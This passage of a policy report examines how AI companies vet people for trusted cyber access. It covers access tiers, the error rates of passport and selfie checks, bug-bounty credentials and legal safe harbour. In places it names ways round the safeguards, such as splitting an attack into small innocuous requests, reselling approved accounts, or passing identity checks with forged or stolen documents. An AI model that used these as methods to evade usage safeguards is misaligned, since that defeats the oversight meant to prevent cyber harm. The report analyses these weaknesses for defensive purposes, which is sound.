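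OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned work. For Red, OpenAI requires "stronger verification", but its help pages, unlike Anthropic's, don't list the certificates or documents that qualify, so applicants can't know in advance whether their evidence is sufficient and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI treats similar applicants alike. The lack of a list also makes it harder for an impostor to prepare the right documents.

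The ecosystem factor probably favours large and well-connected organisations. OpenAI first named members in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Eight of the 17 companies were banks or asset managers, such as JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and most of the others were large technology or security firms. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to security teams, and small specialist firms were among the first recipients. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees Daybreak access.

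Individuals follow a different route. According to OpenAI, before they can verify their identity they need a paid plan, a physical security key, and a setting called Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with safer ways to log in. OpenAI turns down anyone the identity check shows to be under 18. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI first announced that individual accounts would need a security key from 1 September, and later gave existing members until 1 October.

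Every Daybreak user must accept a policy that prohibits attacks on systems and dual-use work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A tester with permission to examine only a bank's website would break this rule by also testing its payment system. OpenAI relies on the user's agreement to this policy, much as Anthropic relies on an in-house team's confirmation.

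Approval for Daybreak takes effect only once an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users also have to turn on a setting before making a request. Most Anthropic customers on business plans have to take a similar step. These steps keep the looser safeguards away from employees who don't need them.

### Stored records and lost access

A patient attacker can pass every check described so far, so both companies also want to be able to see what members do. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme and, by default, has people review requests that its automatic systems flag. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support that review, so Anthropic admits organisations there only if they have a retention exemption.

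Those exemptions are for organisations that already have zero data retention for the Fable or Mythos models. They can use the programme on the same terms, but only for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme under which eligible organisations would keep the data in cloud storage they control.

OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. An organisation that wants it has to arrange it separately, for the exact account and service it will use. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

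Stored records of prompts are a drawback for penetration testers, whose prompts may describe flaws their clients have not fixed yet. Anyone who broke into the records could exploit those flaws. Without the records, though, the AI company would find it much harder to notice someone splitting an attack into small, ordinary-looking requests.

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic also decides what counts as a violation, and the help page describes no appeal process. This is a risk for members who build a business on the programme, particularly since legitimate penetration testing can look like an attack.

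At OpenAI, individuals also lose access if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on their account. Fixing the problem does not restore access. They have to verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may turn them down. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule or explain the result.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and advises them to do so if something has changed or they have better evidence. This helps honest applicants who sent the wrong document, but dishonest ones could also use it to make ten attempts in two to three months. Repeated attempts should be less likely to succeed, because Anthropic can compare each application with that person's earlier ones.

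### A four-person testing firm

Suppose four people have run a penetration testing firm for three years. Two of them hold a recognised certificate in offensive security. The firm has no accreditation, and one of the four has a CVE credit, but in her own name rather than the firm's.

The firm needs Red Team Access from Anthropic. If it uses Claude through a Team plan, it first has to move to an Enterprise plan or a Claude Console account, because Team plans qualify only for Defense Access. The employee's CVE credit doesn't count because it isn't in the firm's name, so the firm applies as a smaller testing firm. It sends its registration, a link to its website, the two certificates and a client's test report with the confidential parts blacked out. It also confirms that it has run background checks on all four of its staff and controls their laptops.

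While Anthropic considers this, the firm can start with Defense Access, which it should get within about two days. That approval covers only the firm's own systems and independent research. To work for clients, the firm needs a further approval, normally as a managed service, in which its staff use the model and clients receive only the finished results. The firm can apply for this as soon as it has any tier of access, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If Anthropic met all its targets, the whole process would take a little over two weeks, but in early December, Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand.

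A firm with the same skills that opened eight months ago would not qualify, because its registration would be too recent. It could still qualify by finding a vulnerability in someone's software and being credited in the CVE, since that one credit would replace all four documents. The credit is good evidence of skill, but little evidence that the firm protects its clients' secrets.

The firm has a more basic problem at OpenAI, which limits Daybreak to internal work. The onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which are what the firm sells, and OpenAI also bans customer-facing products. Penetration testing is still one of the main uses of Daybreak Red, and members can test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. For client work, OpenAI points to its Daybreak Partner Program, so the firm would have to apply there.

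The four could instead apply as individuals, each with a paid plan and a hardware key. They would then have Blue, which is of little use for writing exploits and has the same ban on serving customers.

### Other companies, and the missing numbers

Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but their membership of Project Glasswing does not show how they vet people who want to use those models for security work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also lists the chip maker Nvidia as an early member. Nvidia joined OpenAI's programme in April, as did CrowdStrike, another Glasswing partner, so a large company can evidently pass both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviews, despite any differences between them.

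Neither company's help pages give the number of applicants, approvals or refusals. OpenAI has published a target. In April, TestingCatalog reported that the company was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. Anthropic has said how many members Glasswing has, but not how many people are in its verification programme.

Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate a refusal rate or see whether small firms and individuals are refused more often than banks. To estimate how many honest defenders the checks turn away, someone would also have to re-examine a sample of refused applications.

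## How reliable are passport and selfie checks?

Anthropic and OpenAI both start with an identity check, and honest people fail such checks fairly often. A US government agency tested five commercial products with nearly 4,000 people, and the best one rejected about one genuine person in ten. Impostors also get through. In another US test, five of seven document checkers accepted too many fakes.

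### From the photograph to the decision

OpenAI uses the vendor Persona to check identities. A check of this kind usually has six steps:

1. The applicant photographs an identity document. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as it stood in October 2026, accepts passports, national ID cards, residence permits and driving licences, which don't prove nationality. The document must be the physical original, so scans, screenshots and digital licences don't count.
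2. Software looks for signs that the document is fake or no longer valid. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024), from an industry standards body, covers counterfeits, genuine documents that someone has altered, expired or cancelled documents, and false images fed into the software in place of the camera's picture.
3. The applicant takes a selfie, and software scores how closely it resembles the photo on the document. A score above a set threshold counts as a match.
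4. A liveness test checks that the camera is pointing at a real person and not at a printout or a mask. Active tests ask the user to blink or move their head, while passive ones only analyse the picture.
5. The vendor may compare the applicant's details with lists of people under sanctions.
6. The AI company decides whether the applicant is eligible.

OpenAI can therefore still turn down a person who has completed all of Persona's steps. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, told a security researcher by email that Persona's customers choose which checks to run and what to do with the results, and that Persona's staff don't review cases for them (vmfunc, 2026, *the watchers, pt. 2*). OpenAI describes verification as only one part of eligibility.

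List screening produces many false alarms. Song wrote that more than 99% of Persona's hits on sanctions lists and lists of politically prominent people are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40% of these false hits. Someone who shares a name and birth date with a listed person could be flagged by mistake. Song said that OpenAI screens users against sanctions and warning lists, but he didn't mention OpenAI's security programme, so it is unclear whether its applicants go through the same screening.

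### What happened to OpenAI's applicants

Several people posted on OpenAI's forum in 2026 about failed applications. These individual reports show what can go wrong, but not how often.

*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* is a report by a security researcher who already belonged to Anthropic's programme. The researcher passed Persona's check, then got the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". The message didn't show which of the two applied, and a better photograph might fix an identity problem but not an ineligible account. The researcher suspected a bug, possibly caused by first applying through the form for organisations by mistake. A colleague on the same team got in after a few tries on different devices, but OpenAI's support staff replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals.

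Other applicants had trouble with the document check. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, wrote that he was a certified bug-bounty hunter working with a Saudi platform, and that the check kept looping after about ten attempts with his ID card and passport. A South Korean applicant in the same thread failed more than 100 times to capture a national ID card. After that, OpenAI's system rejected the account before Persona opened a check. The applicant had since obtained a passport with a chip but had no way to submit it. Both said their countries were on OpenAI's supported list.

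The South Korean applicant may have hit an automatic limit on repeated attempts. OpenAI warns that trying to verify more than once may lead to a block, although the warning mainly concerns people who try to verify several accounts. Such limits hinder impostors, but this one may have locked out someone whose only problem was a camera that couldn't read a card. Support staff said they couldn't share the criteria.

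In August, some approved users lost their access. The user who started the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had used the programme for more than a month when their access disappeared without an email or warning. Support staff blamed a technical issue that affected a limited number of users and told the user to reapply. The user did so and was found ineligible, a result that support staff called definitive. Two other users in the thread had lost access at about the same time.

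OpenAI acknowledged the problem on a help page archived on 20 August. It said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, and added, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." It didn't explain the issue. If the fault had let in people who didn't meet the rules, the original approvals were wrong and the later refusals may have been correct. If it had cancelled valid approvals, OpenAI made a second mistake when it refused those users. The wording fits the first explanation slightly better, but users who were told only that they were "ineligible" couldn't tell which had happened.

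The August page ruled out retries and appeals. By 21 November, OpenAI allowed applicants to submit again if the verification screen offered them another attempt.

### How often the checks fail

OpenAI and Persona haven't published failure rates for these applicants. The US Department of Homeland Security tested similar products in a 2025 programme called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. The department set minimum standards for each step and measured how many products met them. It hid the vendors' names, so outsiders can't tell which results are a vendor's unless that vendor identifies itself.

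| Step | Products tested | Met the standard for accepting genuine users | Met the standard for stopping fakes or impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Face match | 16 | At least 10 | 7 (against demographically similar impostors) |
| Liveness test | 18 | 10 | 4 |

Document checks did worst. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one product rejected only 0.6% of real documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of real documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes. The real documents came from Maryland and California, so the results reveal little about how these products would handle a Saudi or South Korean card. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reported that in an earlier round of tests, the type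 of document, the state that issued it and the phone that photographed it all affected accuracy. Officials withheld the exact error rates from that round to avoid helping fraudsters.

The accuracy of face matching depends heavily on which vendor the company picks. The product from Paravision, one of five that met all the department's stricter goals, failed to match fewer than 0.08% of genuine users. Three other products failed to match more than half. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* also reports that the median product wrongly accepted impostors 11 times as often when they were demographically similar to the person they claimed to be. A thief who can choose among stolen passports would presumably choose one with a similar face.

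Liveness tests that stop more attacks often reject more real people. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that one active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real people. Most of the passive products accepted enough real people, but only one of the 12 stopped enough attacks.

Liveness checks also tend to reject more real people in poor light. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine passive liveness products on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. Seven products kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone in office lighting with a member of staff helping. Four did so when volunteers in a well-lit room followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and only one did in near darkness. The researchers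 estimate that a typical product would reject 1.4% of real people in office light and 5.4% in low light. One product rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22.

An applicant has to pass every step, so the errors add up. If three steps each independently reject 5% of honest people, about 14% will fail at least one. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues worked with the US General Services Administration to test the whole process in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. Between 2023 and 2024, 3,991 people across the United States and its territories tried to verify their identities on their own phones. Four of the five products rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of them, and the fifth rejected 53.1%.

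Even the best of these products turned away honest people at twice the 5% rate used in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants. But the participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again with a better picture. Retries would probably help many people pass if the problem was poor lighting or an unsteady hand, but would do less for someone whose document the software doesn't recognise.

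### Skin tone and country of birth

Fatima and colleagues found that one product, which rejected 15.8% of people overall, rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin. These differences were larger than chance would explain. Another product rejected unusually few Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. Two of the five products treated all groups alike within the margin of error, so unequal treatment isn't inevitable with this technology.

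Poor photographs cause some of the errors. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards agency NIST with results updated in March 2025, explains that software more often fails to match two photos of the same person when one is badly lit, and that cameras often underexpose dark skin. The rate of wrongful matches between different people also varies by demographic group, even when the photographs are good.

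NIST found in 2019 that wrongful match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while wrongful rejection rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. Wrongful matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. The most accurate algorithms probably have smaller gaps, and algorithms have improved since then. For a South Korean, these results mainly mean that an impostor could more easily use their passport. They don't explain why an honest South Korean would fail the check, and in the forum case the software stopped before comparing faces.

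### Forged papers, bought accounts and security keys

Someone who puts their own photo on a forged document will pass the face match and the liveness test, because the face in the photo is theirs. The forgery can only be caught at the document check, which was the weakest step in the government's tests. Someone with a stolen but genuine passport has to get past the face match and the liveness test instead.

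None of these steps would catch a person who gets approved under their own name and then lends or sells the account. Criminals already resell ordinary accounts, and an account with looser safeguards would presumably sell for more.

OpenAI's security-key rule addresses a different danger, the theft of an honest member's account. A security key is a small device that holds a secret code and uses it to answer a challenge from the website at login. The code never leaves the device, and the answer works only for the real site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. OpenAI requires a certified key whose code nobody can copy or back up, and it checks the key's model during registration. A passkey (a similar code) stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet the requirement, but members can keep one as a second way to log in, which a thief could also target.

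The key shows that the person logging in has it, but not who they are or what they intend. A member who sells an account can mail the key to the buyer. The rule can also lock honest users out of their accounts. A member who loses every key and login method can use a recovery code after a 48-hour wait, but one who has also lost the recovery codes may never get the account back.

### The dispute over Persona

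Applicants must also trust the vendor with a copy of their passport and a photo of their face. On 16 February 2026, vmfunc and two other researchers reported finding 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a public test site. The code described 269 possible checks. These included facial comparisons with watchlists and politicians, and searches for news linking a person to subjects such as terrorism or espionage, according to Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. The code also included tools for reporting suspicious activity to financial authorities in the United States and Canada.

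Persona confirmed that the files should not have been public but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that the site held no customer data or passwords. The files were a readable version of code that every visitor's browser already downloads, and Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about it. The company later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). A list of features in shared code is poor evidence of what Persona does for any one customer.

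The researchers also asked about a Persona server named "openai-watchlistdb". Public records showed that it had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks. Song replied that the server compares only a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, and that it stores nothing and contains no code for analysing faces. He also wrote that Persona sends no OpenAI data to the financial authorities. He backed this with a signed statement. Anyone can check the server's name and dates, but outsiders can't inspect the server itself, and vmfunc presents his answers as Persona's unverified position.

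According to Song, OpenAI's retention period for identity data is one year, and the maximum for Persona's customers is three. Investigators can use the records during that year to trace someone who misuses a model, but the records could also be stolen. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users through a contractor other than Persona. Theft is a particular concern for security researchers because many of them work under pseudonyms, as vmfunc does, and a stolen file could connect those names to faces and home addresses.

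By vmfunc's count, Song fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions and partly answered three. He left open, among other points, whether the police can obtain the records of people a company has screened and rejected.

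## How can bug-bounty hunters and independent researchers qualify?

Bug-bounty hunters who work alone can apply for the lowest tier at Anthropic or OpenAI, and a good track record can help them get accepted. It doesn't qualify them for the higher tiers that cover writing exploits, which both companies reserve almost entirely for organisations.

### Who the hunters are

Most hunters are young, and most live outside the United States. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 hunters on Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform. Of these, 92% were 34 or younger, including about 3% who were under 18, and 66% hunted part time. India, Bangladesh and Egypt ranked ahead of the United States as home countries. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) found that 22% of that platform's community lived in India and 15% in the United States. Of the researchers HackerOne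 surveyed, 44% described themselves as independent and 38% as cybersecurity professionals.

HackerOne's top bug-bounty hunter earned $1,079,738 in a year, while the average was $39,500 and the median $13,800. The average and median probably overstate typical earnings, because they seem to leave out hunters who earned little or nothing. HackerOne programmes paid $81 million in bounties that year, which would cover only about 2,050 people at the stated average.

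Bug-bounty hunters and independent researchers find many flaws. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties between July 2025 and June 2026. The share of all known vulnerabilities these reports represent is hard to calculate because many bounty findings never reach a public catalogue.

### What can stand in for an employer

A bug-bounty hunter without an employer can point to CVE credits, a platform ranking, published research, code they maintain, or references from other researchers. An impostor can fake each of these to some degree, and all of them favour people who are already established.

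CVE credits are hard to invent because anyone can look up the entry. But an applicant could plant a flaw in a small project they control and then report it, and people with little skill can now use AI models to find real flaws. The credits also favour people who study downloadable software. HackerOne found that 96% of its researchers test web applications and only 14% test desktop software. A flaw in one company's website usually gets no CVE, since only that company has to fix it, so a hunter with a hundred accepted website reports may have no CVE credits.

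Rankings on bug-bounty platforms count website flaws and are based on confirmed reports. HackerOne gives each hunter a score called Signal, based on the quality of their past reports. It also has a stricter status called Clear, which requires a criminal background check and at least $15,000 in lifetime bounties, according to HackerOne's *ID Verification*. The median hunter earns less than that in a year, by HackerOne's own figures. An impostor might get around these checks by buying or borrowing a well-ranked account.

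Newcomers have the most trouble with rankings. The team behind Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than it could handle. It set a minimum HackerOne Signal score of 1.0 but at first let newcomers send a limited number of reports (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since 19 February, newcomers have had to contact the security team over Slack instead. GitHub split its bounty scheme into a public and a private one in July (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). The curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool, stopped paying bounties in January but still accepts reports through HackerOne (curl, 2026). Beginners who can afford to work unpaid can build a record in programmes like curl's.

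An AI company can judge published research directly, though a language model can now write a convincing article about someone else's discovery. AppSec Santa (2026), a single-author newsletter, describes an application to Anthropic's verification programme in May. The author had asked Claude how a computer worm stole login tokens, including those of Anthropic's own programming tool, and Claude refused to answer. The author applied at noon, citing the newsletter's coverage of the worm, and had approval by 3:27 that afternoon. Claude then answered the same question.

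The author concluded from their own case and three companies' announcements of their approvals that Anthropic was probably looking for public work tied to a named organisation. Refused applicants would be less likely to announce the result, so nobody can tell from these cases whether they had published less. Anthropic tells applicants to check that links to their bounty profiles work and are publicly visible, which suggests that its reviewers look at them.

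A record of maintaining popular software is harder to fake than an article, because other people use the code and can inspect every change. Vouching is probably the most useful evidence for newcomers, since an established researcher can recommend a talented beginner who has no credits yet. Vouching helps less if the beginner knows nobody in the field, and the people vouching may be fake.

### The contributor who planted a backdoor

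In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a Linux machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor that a contributor known as Jia Tan had put in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet.

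Jia Tan had started sending patches to the project in late 2021. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer. In 2022 several accounts with no history in the project complained on its mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, did a lot of ordinary, useful work, and released the first version with the backdoor in February 2024. Freund found it before it reached most stable Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

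A month before releasing the backdoored version of xz Utils, Jia Tan had two years of public work and the right to publish new versions of software that much of the internet depends on. Few honest maintainers could have shown better evidence when applying to a trusted access programme such as Anthropic's Defense Access, which is meant for open-source maintainers, among others.

Checking reputation still has some value, because two years of unpaid work would put off most criminals. But a government or a well-funded gang can pay someone to do that work, and AI models that write good patches reduce the effort required. An identity check might have done more against the accounts that pressured Collin. If one person ran them all, that person would have needed separate identity documents for each.

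### Why bounty platforms now ask for passports

HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and only about a quarter were valid, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. AI has made it easy to produce reports that look plausible but are wrong. Banning the people who send them doesn't work well if they can open new accounts.

Bugcrowd began requiring identity verification in May 2026 for anyone submitting to the paid programmes it manages. It said people were using several accounts to get around bans and spread out their submissions, and that some were using its feedback to train AI systems. Hunters must provide a live selfie and a government ID, and they get up to five attempts before they have to ask for help, according to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*.

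HackerOne introduced a similar rule in August. According to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, the company wants to reduce poor reports, process valid ones faster and tie each hunter's reputation to a verified person. Hunters must repeat the ID check every year. If HackerOne's vendor, Veriff, doesn't support a hunter's ID document, HackerOne won't review it by hand or make an exception. Hunters under 18 have to ask support staff about alternatives.

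Both platforms exempt unpaid disclosure programmes, so someone without the required documents can still report a flaw but can't be rewarded. HackerOne already checked identities before paying bounties, so many of these people would have struggled to collect one anyway. The new rule matters more to people who wanted to build a record before dealing with the paperwork.

Identity checks make it harder to keep opening new accounts, but they don't stop people from sending bad reports under their real names. Bugcrowd bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports, but a hunter could still send nine without reaching that limit. Identity checks also cause document problems, like those a Saudi hunter and a South Korean applicant had at OpenAI. Many hunters are in countries such as Bangladesh, Nigeria and Nepal, so it matters a great deal which documents the vendor supports.

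### The case for pseudonyms

Some researchers object to being identified at all. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Claude blocked a question about settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the laws that make banks identify their customers, and notes that under such a system researchers can't do offensive research from an anonymous account.

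Honest researchers can have good reasons to hide their names. A person who reports a flaw may anger the company responsible, a government that was using the flaw, or a criminal gang. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) quotes one researcher who emailed people to warn them about a security incident and was then confronted by police with machine guns. Ten years of accepted reports under one pseudonym are also as good a sign of skill as ten years under a legal name.

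The main objection to accepting pseudonyms is that they are easy to replace. Someone who loses access under one name can come back under another, and if a pseudonymous user helps to attack a hospital, investigators may have nobody to question. Jia Tan, the pseudonymous maintainer who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, lost their reputation in a day, but whoever was using the name may have suffered no consequences.

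A platform can reduce this conflict by learning a hunter's legal name and keeping it from everyone else. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* encourage people who want to remain anonymous to submit under a pseudonym. HackerOne also gives verified hunters a forwarding address that hides their real email. This protects a hunter from an angry company, but not from a court order or a breach of the platform's records.

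A pseudonymous record is harder to use in an application for AI access. Anthropic wants the name on any evidence to match the person it is verifying, so a researcher who has published under a handle must either reveal that the handle is theirs or apply without that record.

### Permission without a client

Hunters have no client to sign a contract, so a bounty's published rules take its place. The rules list the systems that hunters may test, called the scope, and the methods they may not use. Many bounties also have a safe-harbour clause, in which the company promises to treat research within the rules as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

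Bug-bounty hunters are in one respect easier to check than penetration testers, whose contracts are private, because an AI company can often look up a bounty's scope on a public web page. Anthropic counts independent bounty research as internal use if it follows the bounty's rules, so hunters don't need the extra approval that a firm needs for client work.

Private bounties are harder to check. Veriff, which inspects hunters' passports for HackerOne, runs its own invite-only bounty on the platform Intigriti and keeps the details confidential. It asks applicants for a platform profile, a summary of their experience and examples of past valid findings. Anyone who starts testing before Veriff accepts them is unauthorised and gets no safe harbour.

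A safe-harbour clause also binds only the company that wrote it, so it doesn't protect a hunter who strays onto a supplier's server from legal action by the supplier. These clauses are often weak or missing. diostatus (2026), a public scorecard, found in June that only one of the 100 largest US companies offered full safe harbour, although it graded only 22 of them directly from the text of their policies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan jointly published advice in July on running a disclosure programme, with suggested safe-harbour wording.

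Researchers find many flaws in systems that no company has invited them to test. In Bugcrowd's survey, 65% of hunters had not reported a flaw because they saw no clear way to do so. Researchers who do report flaws face different consequences depending on where they are.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research, which it defines as work done solely to test, investigate or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The department can withdraw this policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Copyright law also restricts breaking digital locks, and its exemption for security research is temporary. According to *Policy Pulse*, supporters had until 24 August 2026 to petition for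 its renewal. *Policy Pulse* also reported that in July a federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on iPhone exploits because of trade secrets.

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has no defence for good-faith research, so a researcher who enters a system without permission can commit an offence whatever the motive. On 9 December 2026 the government published a plan that promises researchers a legal defence, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), but the government had not yet published the bill.

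EU law requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access in all but minor cases and to name a body that coordinates disclosure, but it only encourages them to protect researchers. Since 2023, Belgium has protected those who meet certain conditions, such as reporting the flaw promptly. Latvia proposed a law in July 2026 that would let researchers probe the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure without asking first. They could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery", according to *Policy Pulse*.

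India, the largest source of hunters on both platforms, has no such protection. Under its Information Technology Act, anyone who accesses a computer without the owner's permission can be liable for compensation, and can go to prison for up to three years if they acted dishonestly or fraudulently. An honest researcher could argue that the criminal part doesn't apply, but only after the police or the company had taken action.

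Pisaniello and colleagues found that American and British anti-hacking laws lead researchers to abandon projects, stockpile flaws or leave the field. The laws also affect AI access, because OpenAI forbids dual-use work without proper authorisation. A Belgian researcher could argue that the law itself authorises an uninvited test, but an Indian researcher could not.

### A hunter who needs to prove a flaw

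Suppose a hunter in Nairobi is testing a company's file-sharing program, which the company's bounty covers. She sends the program a damaged file and it crashes. She suspects an attacker could use the same flaw to take over the server, and wants to prove it.

Her Defense Access from Anthropic covers confirming vulnerabilities, so Claude should help her reproduce the crash and find its cause. Using the crash to take control of the server is exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. The boundary is unclear in practice, because the most convincing way to confirm a serious flaw is to exploit it. OpenAI is more explicit and puts proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack works, in Daybreak Red.

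Anthropic's older rules were less restrictive for independent researchers. The September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), listed "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" among the work Anthropic would no longer block by default. Under the October tiers, individuals cannot get access for penetration testing or exploit development.

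The proof could be worth a good deal to her. Veriff's bounty pays €300 to €1,000 for a medium flaw and €2,000 to €2,500 for a critical one. On that scale, if the company rated her crash as medium because she couldn't prove it was critical, she would lose €1,000 to €2,200. Some bounties won't accept certain reports without proof. Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne excludes missing best practices in email security unless the hunter has a working proof of concept. Sending unproven reports could also damage her standing on a platform. Bugcrowd, for example, limits how many reports a hunter with a poor record can have under review.

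Many hunters are in her position. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 50% of researchers used AI to produce proofs of concept and 47% used it to write or refine exploit code. Bounty platforms are asking for better proof because they have been flooded with bad AI-generated reports. But AI companies don't give individuals access to their best tools for producing that proof.

She could write the exploit by hand, if she has the skill and time, or use an open-weight model, which would probably help but may be less capable. She could also report the crash and let the company's own team, which may have Red Team Access, work out how serious it is. She would then never have the exploit, which might be the safest arrangement. But security leaders told HackerOne that validating a critical finding already takes 30 hours on average, and the number of valid reports waiting for a fix rose 131% between 2024 and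 2026. A busy team may not spend days on a crash that the hunter couldn't show to be dangerous.

Her last option is to register a company. If the program's maker credits that company in a CVE, she can apply to Anthropic as a testing firm. She would then have to meet the same security requirements as a larger firm, including a background check on herself as the only employee.

One reason to treat organisations differently is that someone who works alone has no colleague to notice a stolen laptop or suspicious behaviour. This matters more for working exploits than for crash reports, because exploits are more useful to a thief. But a one-person company has no such colleague either. A researcher who registered a company would mostly gain better security for her devices and account, which Anthropic could require of individuals directly.

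## How can a company's staff, contractors and clients be vetted?

Anthropic and OpenAI check an organisation before approving it, but they let the organisation choose which of its staff will use the model. A bank with Red Team Access can let up to 75 people use a model that writes exploits, and Anthropic may know the names of only two of them, the person who applied and the leader of the testing team.

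Employers are better placed than AI companies to vet their staff, because they can interview people, call former managers and notice odd behaviour at work. But an AI company that relies on an employer's vetting also inherits the employer's mistakes, and usually can't detect them.

### From the approved firm to its clients' customers

The table follows the chain outwards from the approved firm, using Anthropic's rules as of 2 December 2026 and OpenAI's as of 30 November.

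| Who | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Verifies the business and reviews its security work | Verifies the business and judges whether it is suitable |
| The person applying | Checks identity; must be an owner or administrator of the account | An administrator must approve and submit the application |
| Other staff | The firm adds them, and attests to background checks in the two higher tiers | The firm adds them; the rules mention no background checks |
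| Outside testers | Their own firm should apply | No access for third parties |
| Clients | The firm chooses them; they never use the model directly | The same, through a partner programme |
| Clients' customers | No check described | No check described |

Anthropic checks people and businesses through Persona, the vendor OpenAI also uses, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. On Claude's Team plan, every user in a verified organisation gets Defense Access. On the Enterprise plan, the organisation's administrator assigns it by role. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for security staff and for developers who do some security work, and no special access for everyone else.

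Because Defense Access doesn't require background checks, a firm can give it to a new employee without one.

Some customers reach Claude through another company's product, which adds another administrator. Tech Dev Notes (2026) archived the June instructions for Cursor, an AI programming tool. A Cursor customer applied on behalf of a group, such as its security team. Anyone in that group could then use the looser safeguards, so whoever managed the group's membership decided who got access.

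Employers also have to close the accounts of people who leave. An AI company won't normally know that a customer has dismissed a tester, so the tester keeps access until the employer acts. Single sign-on makes this easier, because the employer can shut off a person's access to every service at once. OpenAI requires it for Daybreak Red, but Anthropic requires it only for Specialized Access.

Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself. Otherwise, a bank's approval would extend to people it didn't hire, working on laptops it doesn't control. The rule is less clear for a freelancer working in the bank's own team for six months. Freelancers can't get Red Team Access as individuals, but the bank could give one a company laptop and email address and name them as part of the team. It is unclear from Anthropic's help page whether that is acceptable.

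### What a firm may do for its clients

A firm needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic divides these into three types:

- **Managed service:** the firm's staff use Claude for a client, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or repaired code.
- **Constrained product:** customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't give the model instructions or see its raw output.
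- **Unconstrained product:** anything else that customers use, such as a tool that lets them type their own prompts.

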